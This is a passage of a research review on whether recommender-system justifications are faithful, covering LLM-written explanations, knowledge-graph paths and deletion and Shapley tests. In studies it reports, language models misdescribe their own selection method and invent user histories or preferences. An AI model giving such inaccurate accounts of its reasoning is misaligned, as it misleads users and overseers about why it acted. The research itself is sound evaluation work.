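In a simpler demonstration, Sani and colleagues compared "I loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view" with a scrambled version, "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I", and the pair got a BERTScore of 0.94. Older measures that count shared words, such as BLEU, can instead give low scores to sentences with similar meanings. A sentence about watching the sunset from a top-floor lounge got a BLEU score of zero against a reference about the sunset view from a rooftop bar.

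The reference contains only what one customer chose to mention, so the low precision does not mean that most of the generated statements were false. If the sweater is warm but the customer wrote nothing about warmth, a text calling it warm loses precision. The generators also had to predict what a customer would write without seeing the review, which would be difficult for a person too. Kabongo and Guigue call the unsupported statements hallucinations, but their test cannot separate invented features from real ones that the customer left out.

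Kabongo and Guigue also used a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and found some outright contradictions. For XRec, contradiction outweighed support in four of the five categories. The two methods ranked the generators very differently. XRec had the highest precision in four categories when a language model compared each statement with the whole reference, but the lowest in four when the second model compared statements in pairs. The benchmark is therefore a weak guide to which generator is best, but the finding of poor agreement with the reviews is fairly secure because both methods produced it. XRec also ran on a small language model from 2023, and current models might do better.

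None of these scores measures faithfulness, because the benchmark never looks at a recommender.

### Selecting statements instead of writing them

Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue propose that systems select from statements reviewers have already made about the item instead of writing free text. The system then cannot invent a feature, but a reviewer may still be mistaken, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a sweater runs small.

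They tested which methods could best predict the statements a user would make in her own review. Simply ranking statements by how often the user had made them about other products worked well. For toys, this method scored 0.27 on a ranking measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for ExpGCN, a more complex system that learns from links between users, items and statements. In the other three categories, the two scored about the same. Someone who often writes that toys are easy to assemble will probably write it again, but her reviewing habits don't explain why a shop recommended the toy.

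In *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (Kabongo, 2026), a language model reads the user's history and a description of the item, and ranks candidate statements about the item by cosine similarity. Its first choice matched the user's review about 21 per cent of the time for toys, compared with less than 13 per cent for the best earlier methods. Replacing the user's history with another person's cut its score for the top five statements from 30.6 to 17.4. Replacing the item's description with that of a random item barely changed the score, perhaps because all the candidate statements were about the right item. Kabongo acknowledges that such scores do not establish faithfulness.

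### True of the item but wrong for the user

A statement can be true of an item and still be a poor reason for a particular person to choose it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, gives the example of a user who likes warm, funny and comforting films. A recommender suggests a prison drama, which might suit her because it is about hope and redemption, but the justification praises its realistic depiction of suffering. The description is accurate, but it highlights a quality she has tended to avoid. Wang calls such justifications preference-inconsistent.

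To measure the problem, Wang extracts the features that a justification mentions and checks them in two ways. The factual error rate is the average share of a justification's features that are missing from the item's recorded attributes. The preference error rate is the average share that the user's past reviews do not support. A feature passes the preference check if the user has praised it before, or if it is close in meaning to the average of the features she has praised (cosine similarity above 0.4). The similarity test avoids counting every new interest as an error. If a justification mentions four features, of which one is missing from the item's records and two fail the preference check, its factual error rate is 25 per cent and its preference error rate is 50 per cent.

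Wang compared several systems, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, with a new method called PURE. The table gives the factual error rate, then the preference error rate, in per cent.

| System | Books | Films and TV | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPLER | 41.1 / 55.5 | 35.5 / 49.5 | 52.6 / 46.7 |
| LLMXRec | 38.6 / 51.4 | 31.5 / 45.5 | 48.9 / 51.2 |
| G-Refer | 11.2 / 45.5 | 9.5 / 31.5 | 18.6 / 55.2 |
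| PURE | 9.8 / 16.8 | 8.2 / 14.5 | 7.3 / 12.1 |

G-Refer retrieves evidence from a graph before it writes, so it makes few factual errors. For books, though, nearly half of the features it mentioned failed the preference check. In one example, it justified recommending *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine* to a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* by emphasising the stress of modern office culture, but the reader's review praised the book's awkward humour and its quiet account of loneliness and healing.

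Wang attributes many of these errors to generic evidence. A very common attribute connects to so many items that it easily ends up in the prompt, even if the user has no particular interest in it. PURE searches for chains that link an item in the user's history to the recommended one, gives less weight to common attributes, and passes on a few varied chains that fit the user's tastes. Without this selection step, its preference error rate for books rose from 16.8 to 38.5 per cent, while factual errors rose by less than two points.

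Fifteen graduate students also compared PURE's texts with G-Refer's for 450 cases, after reading a summary of each user's past reviews. The majority choice agreed with the preference measure in 74.5 per cent of cases for films, 80.4 per cent for books and 84.2 per cent for Yelp. This supports the measure as a summary of what the reviews suggest, but the students were judging other people's tastes from much the same information. The measure also averages everything a user has praised, whereas PURE itself avoids a fixed average because averaging can blur quite different interests.

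Wang treats agreement with the user's preferences as part of faithfulness, but the two can conflict. Suppose the recommender chose the prison drama because it had wrongly inferred that the user enjoys bleak films. A justification about suffering would then be faithful and show her the mistake, while one about hope would fit her tastes better but hide it.

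## Justifications from stated requirements and knowledge graphs

A recommender has less to infer when users state what they want. If someone asks for an action film by Kathryn Bigelow, the system can filter its catalogue by genre and director. The requirements a film meets are then the reason for recommending it, and a language model only has to restate them. A path through a knowledge graph is also a readable reason, but it leaves out more of how the system chose.

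### Restating requirements

Suppose the user also wants a film under two hours long, and the only Bigelow action film in the catalogue is *Point Break*, which runs for 122 minutes. No film meets all three requirements, so the system can relax one of them, for example by dropping the time limit, rather than return nothing. A faithful justification would be "*Point Break* is an action film directed by Kathryn Bigelow. We found none under two hours, so we ignored your time limit."

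A language model could easily leave out the second sentence. The prompt might list only the requirements the film meets, or include an instruction to emphasise the film's appeal. The remaining sentence would be accurate and give two real reasons, but the user would probably assume that the film also met her time limit. She also wouldn't learn that the system could have recommended a different film by keeping the time limit and dropping the director requirement.

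The model might also invent a preference, for instance by writing that *Point Break* suits the user's love of surfing when she never mentioned surfing and may be choosing a film for a friend. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, found this when they asked a language model to explain film recommendations without telling it anything about the user's tastes. It made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, as did two other models, one larger and one smaller. A service that works from stated requirements may have no history to put in the prompt, so it is particularly prone to this error.

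Even a complete list of the requirements a film meets explains only why it was eligible. If twelve films meet them all, something else, such as popularity or price, determines which comes first, and a full justification would mention it. Some requirements also exclude nothing, such as asking for a colour film when every film in the catalogue is in colour.

### How PGPR finds a path

*Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Policy-Guided Path Reasoning (PGPR), a recommender that searches a knowledge graph for paths from a user to new items. The experiments used Amazon products, but the method works the same way for films.

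PGPR first learns an embedding for every entity in the graph, such as a user, film or genre, and for every type of relation. Training adjusts the numbers so that adding a relation's embedding to an entity's gives a result close to the embeddings of the entities it links to. PGPR can then score any film for any user:

score = (user + watched) · film + film's constant

The dot combines the two lists as in matrix factorisation. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (1.0, 0.2) for the user, (0.5, 0.3) for "watched" and (0.8, 0.6) for the film *Dark Water*, whose constant is 0.1. Adding the user and "watched" gives (1.5, 0.5), so the score would be 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.6. Xian and colleagues used 100 numbers instead of two, and their formula does not include a path.

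PGPR next uses an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward. The agent starts at the user and takes up to three steps along the graph's links. At each step, PGPR narrows the available links to the 250 that score best for this user, and a neural network called the policy gives each one a probability. If the walk ends at an item, the reward is the item's score divided by the highest score of any item for that user. Otherwise, the reward is zero. For example, if the best film scores 2.0, the reward for reaching *Dark Water* is 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8. Over many walks, training makes the steps that lead to high rewards more probable.

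PGPR makes recommendations by following the most probable steps. In three of the four product categories, it tried 25 first steps for each user, five second steps from each of those, and one final step from each of these, for a total of 125 walks. If several walks reach the same item, PGPR keeps the most probable walk as the explanation. It then ranks the items by their rewards.

### From *Interstellar* to *Dark Water*

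Wardatzky and colleagues ran PGPR on a graph of films and give this path as an example:

user 1455 → watched → *Interstellar* → has genre → drama → is the genre of → *Dark Water*

The output also lists 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, which they describe as the probabilities of the steps. They do not explain the 2.0, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

Suppose the three steps had probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The path's probability would be 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the user had also watched *The Ring*, which shares the horror genre with *Dark Water*, there would be a second path through that genre. If its steps had probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, its probability would be 0.002, and PGPR would show the drama path because it is more probable.

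A template could turn that path into "We recommend *Dark Water* because you watched *Interstellar*, which is also a drama." *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar sentence for films that share a director. A language model might write "If you were moved by the father and daughter in *Interstellar*, try *Dark Water*, a haunting drama about a mother protecting her little girl."

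Only the titles and the word "drama" in the second version come from the path. The family theme is true of both films and may be a better reason to watch *Dark Water*, but the agent had no such link to follow. The path records that the user watched *Interstellar*, not whether it moved her. The template avoids these additions, but it could lead her to expect something like *Interstellar*, when *Dark Water* is a horror film.

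Giving models more of the graph makes their task harder. In a pilot study by Albert and colleagues, one prompt listed more than a dozen relations without marking the path. The models had to work out the reason for the recommendation themselves, and they often added details that were not in the graph.

### How much of the reason the path contains

Xian and colleagues call the path a genuine explanation because the agent finds the item by walking along it. They contrast this with systems that choose an item first and then look for a connecting path. The contrast is fair, since *Dark Water* would not have been a candidate in PGPR if no walk had reached it.

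But a user who reads that both films are dramas may reasonably ask why the system picked this drama. *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?* (Zanon, da Rocha and Manzato, 2023) uses a film graph built from Wikidata in which drama is the most common genre, with almost twice as many films as comedy, the next most common. *Interstellar* is also a science-fiction film by Christopher Nolan, and the path doesn't show why it goes through drama instead. The policy chose both the film and the path, and its roughly 400,000 learned numbers are no easier to put into words than latent factors.

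The path also has no effect on an item's rank once a walk has reached it. PGPR ranks items by reward, which depends on the embedding score. The embeddings reflect what other customers bought as well as facts about the products, so an item could rank highly because of other people's purchases while its path mentions only a category. For clothing and beauty products, the agent reached about 37 items per user and PGPR recommended the ten with the highest rewards, so the path explains only how an item came to be among the 37.

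Xian and colleagues also report that recommending directly from embeddings, with no walking agent, worked slightly better than PGPR, so good recommendations don't depend on the paths. The agent found between 1.4 and 2.0 paths per item on average, depending on the product category, so not every item depends on the path that the user sees. Designers also influence the result, because PGPR's reward uses a set of path patterns that people define in advance, according to *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024).

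Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021), who include some of PGPR's creators, wrote in *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning* that earlier work on such recommenders had largely neglected faithfulness. They compared PGPR with two other systems, and it came last on five of six scores. The scores measured whether the types of path in the explanations matched those in the user's past behaviour. A recommender that chose an unusual item by an unusual path and reported that path accurately would score badly, so the result doesn't settle whether PGPR's paths are its real reasons.

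### Letting a language model choose the path

PGPR's most probable path may not be the one users most want to see, so Balloccu and colleagues proposed choosing paths by three other properties, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Property | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Recency | The user watched the film in the explanation recently |
| Popularity | The shared entity, such as a genre or actor, has many links in the graph |
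| Diversity | The explanations in a list use many different types of link |

The recency score smooths the viewing dates before rescaling them. Each film's value is a weighted average of its own date and the previous film's value. With a weight of 0.3 on the new date, films watched on days 0, 10 and 100 get values of 0, 3 and 32.1, which become 0, 0.09 and 1 after rescaling. The popularity score uses the same calculation with numbers of links instead of dates. Five explanations that use three types of link get a diversity score of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, provided the graph has at least five types.

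Balloccu and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 104 people. About 65 per cent preferred an explanation that mentioned a recent experience, and 70 per cent preferred the more diverse list. Forty per cent preferred a popular entity and 24 per cent an unpopular one. About 74 per cent agreed that explanations with these properties would improve transparency, although none of the properties concerns whether the recommender used the path.

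Zanon, da Rocha and Manzato (2025), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Explanation Metrics in Recommender Systems with LLMs*, used language models to choose the paths. They tested MovieLens for films and LastFM for music, with six recommenders that each suggested five items per user. The language model received the user's 50 most recent items and 40 possible paths for each recommendation, then picked the most relevant path for each. Older methods choose one path at a time, but the language model could consider all five recommendations together and avoid repetition.

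The researchers compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, all old models by now, with formulas that count shared attributes and methods that compare embeddings. They rescaled each of the three measures so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged them into a balance score. The table shows some of the results for films recommended by EASE, a collaborative filter.

| Method of choosing the path | Recency | Popularity | Diversity | Balance |
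|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpLOD (counts shared attributes) | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| PEM (favours more distinctive attributes) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| ComplEX (compares embeddings) | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o mini had the best balance here, though it did not lead on popularity or diversity. A language model came first in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and recommender, with five of six for films and two of six for music. The music results are harder to interpret because LastFM has no listening dates, so play counts stood in for recency. The language models' diversity scores for music also exceeded 1, apparently because the models chose longer paths with several attributes each.

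### Why an appealing path can be the wrong reason

One of the six recommenders suggested the most popular items, so a path from the user's history could not have been the reason for its recommendations. The path could only make them look personal, much as the profiles in Oshchepkov and Tommasel's prompts did. Four of the others were collaborative filters, so a path through a genre or actor could not have been the reason for their recommendations either.

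The problem grows with the number of paths. If each path independently has a one in ten chance of sounding convincing, the chance that at least one of 40 does is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. Real paths overlap, so the true figure would differ, but a selector with many paths will usually find a good-sounding reason, whether or not the recommendation was based on one.

Having a language model choose among PGPR's own paths does less harm. If it picked the horror path to *Dark Water*, the user would see a more sensible connection, and one that the agent had found. But that path would replace one to which the policy assigned three times the probability, and the user would not know that the language model had made the switch.

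Balloccu and colleagues also tried a version that changes the recommendations. It ranks items by a weighted sum of their relevance and the quality of their best explanation, so a film can move up the list because it has an appealing path. The path's appeal is part of the reason for the recommendation, but a sentence written from the path would mention only the shared actor or genre.

The choice of path may affect how well users feel they understand a recommendation, even when the recommender stays the same. Zanon and colleagues (2023) showed 55 people films chosen by EASE, with two sets of template explanations side by side. More participants thought the set with common attributes helped them understand why they got the recommendations, while more found the set with varied, less familiar attributes convincing. Neither difference was statistically significant. Neither set could have been closer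 than the other to the real reason for the recommendations, because EASE had not used attributes.

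## How to test whether a justification is faithful

A score called "faithfulness" may measure only factual accuracy. *HELM* (Mehta, 2026), for example, calculates "explanation faithfulness" as the share of claimed attributes that match an item's records. Wang notes that researchers often reduce faithfulness to factual correctness.

Researchers usually test faithfulness in one of four ways. They compare the inputs a justification cites with the inputs that most influenced the recommendation, delete the cited inputs and rerun the recommender, build a simpler model that imitates the recommender, or change the user's history slightly and see whether the justification changes.

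### An example with three films

Suppose a collaborative filter scores a film by adding up points from each film the user has watched, based on how many viewers the two films share. *Ronin* gets 4.0 points from *Titanic*, 2.4 from *Gladiator* and 0.5 from *Heat*, for a total of 6.9. The next-highest candidate, *Speed*, scores 6.0, so the service recommends *Ronin*. A language model then writes: "You enjoyed *Heat*, so try another tense crime thriller with Robert De Niro."

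The sentence is true and sounds convincing, but *Heat* contributed only 7 per cent of the score. The table shows what happens to *Ronin* when a researcher deletes one film from the user's history, assuming *Speed* still scores 6.0.

| Film cited | Contribution | Share of score | *Ronin*'s score without it | Still recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | 4.0 | 58% | 2.9 | No |
| *Gladiator* | 2.4 | 35% | 4.5 | No |
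| *Heat* | 0.5 | 7% | 6.4 | Yes |

### Overlap with the most influential inputs

The overlap test starts from a list of the inputs that mattered most and counts how many of them the text cites:

precision = important inputs cited ÷ all inputs cited

recall = important inputs cited ÷ all important inputs

If *Titanic* and *Gladiator* count as important, the sentence about *Heat* scores zero for both precision and recall. A sentence citing only *Titanic* would have a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent. Both measures are needed, because a text that listed everything the user had watched would have perfect recall.

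Few recommenders simply add up contributions, so researchers usually have to estimate influence. One method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It considers every possible subset S of the other inputs, measures how much the result f changes when input i joins them, and averages the changes so that every subset size counts equally:

influence of i = (1/n) × Σ [f(S with i) − f(S)] ÷ (number of subsets the size of S)

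Here n is the number of inputs. If f is *Ronin*'s score, the method returns the contributions of 4.0, 2.4 and 0.5. If f is 1 when the service recommends *Ronin* and 0 when it doesn't, the values are 0.5 for *Titanic*, 0.5 for *Gladiator* and 0 for *Heat*, because *Ronin* needs both of the larger contributions to beat *Speed* and *Heat* never changes the result. Which film matters most therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the score or the recommendation.

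Calculating every subset is impractical for long histories, and faster methods give different results. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods of ranking a user's past items by influence. They deleted the items step by step in each method's order and recorded how often the recommended item stayed in the top five. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens, it stayed 41 per cent of the time with their own method, SPINRec, and 81 per cent with a version of SHAP. The same justification could therefore match one method's list well and the other's badly. The comparison favours SPINRec, because it produces several rankings and keeps the one that does best on a test of this kind.

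### Deleting the cited inputs

The deletion test skips the list. A researcher removes the inputs that the text cites, reruns the recommender and sees whether it still recommends the item. Barkan and colleagues also use two graded versions:

score kept = score without the cited inputs ÷ full score

score recovered = score from the cited inputs alone ÷ full score

A faithful justification should have a low score kept and a high score recovered. For the sentence about *Heat*, the score kept is 6.4 ÷ 6.9 = 0.93 and the score recovered is 0.07. For a sentence about *Titanic*, they are 0.42 and 0.58.

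A graded measure is useful because the yes-or-no result depends heavily on the scores of competing items. If *Speed* had scored 6.5, deleting *Heat* would have cost *Ronin* first place, and the sentence about *Heat* would have passed even though *Heat* still accounted for only 7 per cent of the score. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a continuous measure for a similar reason, which is that two explanations can both pass the strict test even when one has a much larger effect than the other.

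Deleting a film can also change the rival's score. If *Titanic* had contributed 3.5 of *Speed*'s 6.0 points, deleting it would leave *Ronin* with 2.9 and *Speed* with 2.5, so the service would still recommend *Ronin*. *Titanic* supplied most of *Ronin*'s score, but in this case it did little to put *Ronin* ahead of *Speed*.

When a user has a long history, removing even the most influential items may not change the recommendation. Barkan and colleagues deleted the four films that SPINRec ranked highest for each MovieLens user, and matrix factorisation still kept the recommended film in its top five 91 per cent of the time. The figure for Yahoo music data was 46 per cent. On MovieLens, a faithful justification naming those four films would therefore usually have failed the strict test.

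In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) reran eleven methods under the same conditions to see how many deletions it takes to remove an item from the list. On MovieLens, where users had about 95 films each, the most successful method for matrix factorisation pushed the item out of the top three 81 per cent of the time, but deleted about 11 films on average. Another method almost always deleted a single film and succeeded 18 per cent of the time. A service is unlikely to name 11 films in a sentence, so a short justification will often have to leave out part of the reason.

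For LightGCN, which also learns from other users' links, the most effective methods deleted up to tens of thousands of links on the larger datasets. These methods start with a large set of deletions and shrink it, so they may remove more links than necessary. Even so, a list of the user's own films could leave out much of what a collaborative filter uses.

### When the evidence is true but hardly matters

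Cao, Dombe and colleagues at Walmart (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, used a form of deletion to test language models on repeat grocery purchases. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a card with 28 facts about a shopper and a product, such as how often she buys it and how long ago she last bought it. The models had to cite exactly three facts and write a short explanation, without access to the recommenders' scores. The researchers then replaced the cited facts with typical values and measured how much worse two trained recommenders became at predicting the next order.

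The results varied widely between datasets. For one recommender on data from Instacart, a grocery delivery service, replacing the three facts GPT-4o chose lowered a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.046, about as much as replacing the three SHAP chose (0.039). On another grocery dataset, replacing SHAP's choices lowered the measure by 0.084, while replacing GPT-4o's raised it by 0.032. Each sample had only 100 shoppers, so small differences mean little. In a separate check of 3,599 Instacart texts, 99.6 per cent of the numbers matched the data. The models were evidently better at reporting evidence correctly than at choosing evidence that affected the ranking.

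This test measures the quality of predictions, so it provides only indirect evidence about faithfulness. A fact could be the real reason for a bad recommendation, yet removing it would improve the ranking.

Deletion can also miss a real influence when facts overlap. The 28 facts in the grocery data include purchases in the last 30, 60 and 90 days. If a researcher replaces only the 30-day fact, the recommender can get nearly the same information from the other two, so the 30-day fact looks unimportant. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such overlaps weaken their results.

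Neither the overlap test nor the deletion test checks the connection a text draws between two items, which is their biggest gap for texts by language models. Suppose the model had written "You enjoyed *Titanic*, so try another film about people in mortal danger." This sentence would do well on both tests because *Titanic* had the most influence, but the filter only compared audiences and had no information about danger. To catch this, a researcher would have to test the theme itself, for instance by rewriting the plot description of *Ronin* and rerunning the recommender. If the recommender is a pure collaborative filter, the score would not change.

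### Agreement with an imitation model

Some researchers explain a recommender through a simpler model that copies it. LIME-RS, an adaptation of LIME, makes many altered versions of a user's history, records how the recommender responds to each, and fits a weighted sum to the responses. The weights then serve as the reasons. The usual check is how often the copy and the original agree:

agreement = cases with the same prediction ÷ all cases tested

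A copy of a recommender can agree with it on every recommendation and still lead to the wrong justification. For example, a copy of the film recommender might swap the two largest contributions, giving *Titanic* 2.4 points and *Gladiator* 4.0. Three films allow eight possible histories. Both models recommend *Ronin* over *Speed* only when the history includes both *Titanic* and *Gladiator*, so they agree in all eight cases. Yet the copy would lead a writer to name *Gladiator* as the main reason. Comparing the models' scores would reveal the error, since *Titanic* alone earns 4.0 points in the original and 2.4 in the copy.

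Agreement between a recommender and a model that imitates it measures how closely their outputs match, but not whether the justifications written from the imitation are accurate. In Lei and colleagues' study, the model that imitated the recommender most closely still invented purchases, which the agreement scores did not reveal.

### Stability when the history changes

A user might lose confidence in a service that gave a different reason for the same film after one accidental click. Stability tests measure how similar the texts remain when a researcher alters the history:

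stability = average similarity between the text for the original history and the text for the altered one

In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 20 simulated shoppers and four language models of different sizes. They altered the shopping histories in five ways: adding random items, shuffling the order, adding items from categories the shopper rarely used, replacing items with ones from other categories, and removing details such as dates and ratings. They then scored similarity from 0 to 1 by combining measures of shared words, shared keywords, phrasing and length.

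In one example, the original justification for recommending a smartphone was the shopper's consistent interest in mobile devices and accessories. After the researchers added random books and household goods, the justification referred to browsing "across electronics and various product categories". The four models had average scores between 0.49 and 0.53, and the largest was the most stable.

These scores are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't report how similar two texts would be if a model wrote both from the same unaltered history. Language models often reword an answer when asked twice, and some of that rewording would lower the stability score on all four measures. Average stability also barely fell as the changes to the history became more severe, from 0.533 for the mildest to 0.524 for the most severe, so much of the difference between texts may have had little to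 do with the history.

A stable text can also be completely unfaithful. The sentence about Robert De Niro could stay the same through every change to the user's history without ever giving a reason the recommender used. But a faithful text should change if the user removes *Titanic*, because the reason for the recommendation has changed. Zhang and colleagues accept that a score can be low because the text properly changed to reflect new information. A more informative test would first change inputs the recommender ignores, such as viewing order in the film example, and check that the stated reasons stay the same. It would then change inputs the recommender uses and check that the stated reasons change to match.

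### When the language model also picks the items

If a language model chooses the items as well as justifying them, there is no separate record of what contributed to each choice to compare with the text. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't provide one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Researchers can still test the model without examining its internals, by removing some of the information they gave it about the user and asking again.

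In *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems*, Silva (2025) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B to suggest two items that would suit a user or playlist and two that would not, then to explain each choice in response to a separate prompt. Newer models have since overtaken all four. For films and books, the models received three items that a user liked and three that the user disliked. The film preferences came from 94 participants in Silva's earlier user study, and the book preferences from 100 readers. For songs, the models received the title and first five tracks of 100 playlists.

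Six inputs have only 64 possible subsets, so Silva could run the recommendation prompt on every subset, record whether the item still appeared, and calculate exact Shapley values. The test relies on feature importance agreement, the principle that an input that matters to the recommendation should matter equally in the explanation. Silva counted an input as important if its Shapley value was above 0.1. The table gives average recall and then precision, in per cent, for the items that the models expected users to like.

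| Model | Films | Songs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77 / 72 | 66 / 66 | 19 / 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 / 72 | 64 / 63 | 20 / 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69 / 66 | 39 / 58 | 13 / 24 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67 / 61 | 56 / 80 | 28 / 49 |

For films, the explanations included most of the inputs that mattered, but more than a quarter of the inputs they included did not matter. For books, the explanations left out most of the inputs that mattered. Silva suggests that the models may know less about books than about films.

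Part of the gap may arise because Silva counted citations by searching for exact titles. In one example, Llama's text names five of the reader's six books, but the reported precision of 0.25 implies that the search found only four. The text omits the long subtitle of one of the five. Such omissions are probably more common for books than for films.

Overlap also ignores which inputs a text stresses most. Silva therefore had GPT-4o rank the inputs by the importance that each explanation gave them, and calculated a weighted coverage from the top three:

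weighted coverage = influence of the top-ranked input + ½ × influence of the next + ⅓ × influence of the one after

Mixtral justified recommending *The Godfather* to one user by writing that she liked action films and that this was not a horror film.

| Film in the prompt | User's opinion | Influence | Rank in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* | Liked | −0.25 | 1 |
| *Charlie's Angels* | Liked | −0.15 | 2 |
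| *Scary Movie* | Disliked | 0.43 | 3 |
| *Scream* | Disliked | 0.38 | 4 |
| *Friday the 13th* | Disliked | 0.13 | 5 |
| *Thelma & Louise* | Liked | 0.45 | Not mentioned |

The text cited five films, including three of the four important ones, so its recall was 75 per cent and its precision 60 per cent. But the two action films it cited first had made Mixtral less likely to recommend *The Godfather*, and it left out the most influential film. Its weighted coverage was −0.25 − 0.075 + 0.144, or about −0.18.

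Silva counts an explanation as unfaithful if its weighted coverage is below 0.5, a threshold chosen by looking at the results. For books, at least three quarters of each model's explanations fell below it. But the threshold is too strict for some recommendations. If all six inputs mattered equally, each would have an influence of about 0.17, and even a text that ranked them perfectly would score only 0.31.

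The Shapley values also show when the user's tastes played no part. They add up to the difference between the result with all six inputs and the result with none. If a model would suggest *The Godfather* to anyone, the values add up to zero, and an explanation based on the user's tastes is probably misleading. Silva concludes that no available test is enough to prove that an explanation is faithful.

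### Reasons written before the choice

A model's stated reason can only have influenced its choice of item if the model wrote the reason before choosing. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested for this influence by editing the reasoning that a model used before naming an item. Removing the item's category from the reasoning cut the share of cases with the right item in the top five from 11.7 to 5.4 per cent, so the reasoning clearly affected the choice. But deleting five random words also cut the share by nearly a fifth, so the model was responding to details of wording as well as to the reasons.

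Hou, Wang and Kang (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, test the two steps separately. Their model first writes claims about the user, such as that she prefers comfortable headphones, and cites past reviews as evidence. It then predicts her next purchase from only the claims and the cited reviews. To test the first step, they hide a cited review and, separately, a similar one that the model did not cite. Hiding the cited review should make the claim less likely. To test the second step, they delete the claim, leave the reviews in place, and measure the change in an item's lead over its strongest rival:

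influence of a claim = lead with the claim − lead without it

A true claim can fail the test if it repeats another claim or adds little to the reviews. The test also uses the product that the user bought next, which was among the model's top ten recommendations only 4 to 7 per cent of the time. It therefore mostly measures whether a claim helps an item that the user would never have seen recommended. Hou and colleagues also train the model to do well on both tests, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be for a model not trained on them.

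### Sums and averages in group recommendations

In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) compared what language models said about their method with known rules for choosing on behalf of a group. They generated 1,500 imaginary groups of four people, who each rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. Four language models picked ten items for each group and explained their procedure. The researchers compared these lists with those from several rules, including additive aggregation, which adds up the four ratings for each item and picks the items with the highest totals.

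Three of the four models produced lists closest to the additive rule, but their explanations mostly referred to averaging. The explanations are still consistent with the lists, because everyone rated every item, so averaging divides every sum by four and cannot change the order. For example, an item rated 90, 80, 70 and 60 beats one rated 95, 95, 50 and 40 under both rules, with a sum of 300 against 280 and an average of 75 against 70. The rules can give different orders only when ratings are missing. An item with a single rating of 90 would beat both of these items on average but lose to both on the sum.

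There is better reason to doubt Gemma 3. When it chose from 25 items, 74 per cent of its justifications described averaging as the method, but its lists were closest to a rule that picks the items with the highest single rating. That rule would put the item with two ratings of 95 first. The evidence is slight, though. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Gemma's lists scored 0.95 for the highest-rating rule and 0.91 for the additive one. Random lists scored about 0.67, because picking ten of 25 items produces a lot of overlap.

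The vaguer claims are a bigger problem. With 25 items, 76 per cent of Llama 3.1's explanations cited popularity without defining it, for example by calling the items well liked by the group. With 75 items, 64 per cent of Mistral NeMo's explanations mentioned diversity, but the items had only numbers for names and no descriptions, so it is unclear how a list could have been diverse. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may have combined several criteria. That would explain why their lists matched the additive rule less closely as the number of items grew, but mistakes in handling 300 ratings would explain it equally well.

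Swapping two group members' ratings for an item would help test whether a model averages ratings, which a deletion test would not establish. The swap leaves the item's average unchanged, so a model that relied only on averages should return the same list.

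## What users report about transparency

Researchers measure perceived transparency by showing people a recommendation with its justification and asking how much they agree with a statement about the text, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compare the average ratings for different kinds of text.

### Different questions with the same name

Tintarev and Masthoff define transparency in terms of how the system works, but many questionnaires instead measure whether users understand why they saw an item. Wardatzky and colleagues pointed out this mismatch and had participants rate one statement about the system's transparency and another about why they saw the recommendation.

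Other researchers use the same terms differently. The questionnaire in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) also covers both questions, but it uses "system transparency" to mean that users understand why the system recommended the items. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, use Balog and Radlinski's statement about the basis of a recommendation, and that statement could refer to either.

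| Study | Name of the measure | What participants rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wardatzky and colleagues | Transparency | Whether the text makes the system more transparent |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | Perceived understanding | Whether it helps them understand why they saw the recommendation |
| *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* | System transparency | Whether they understand why the system recommended the items |
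| *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* | Explanation transparency | Whether the text makes the recommendation process clear |
| Feng and colleagues | Transparency | Whether the text helps them understand the basis of the recommendation |

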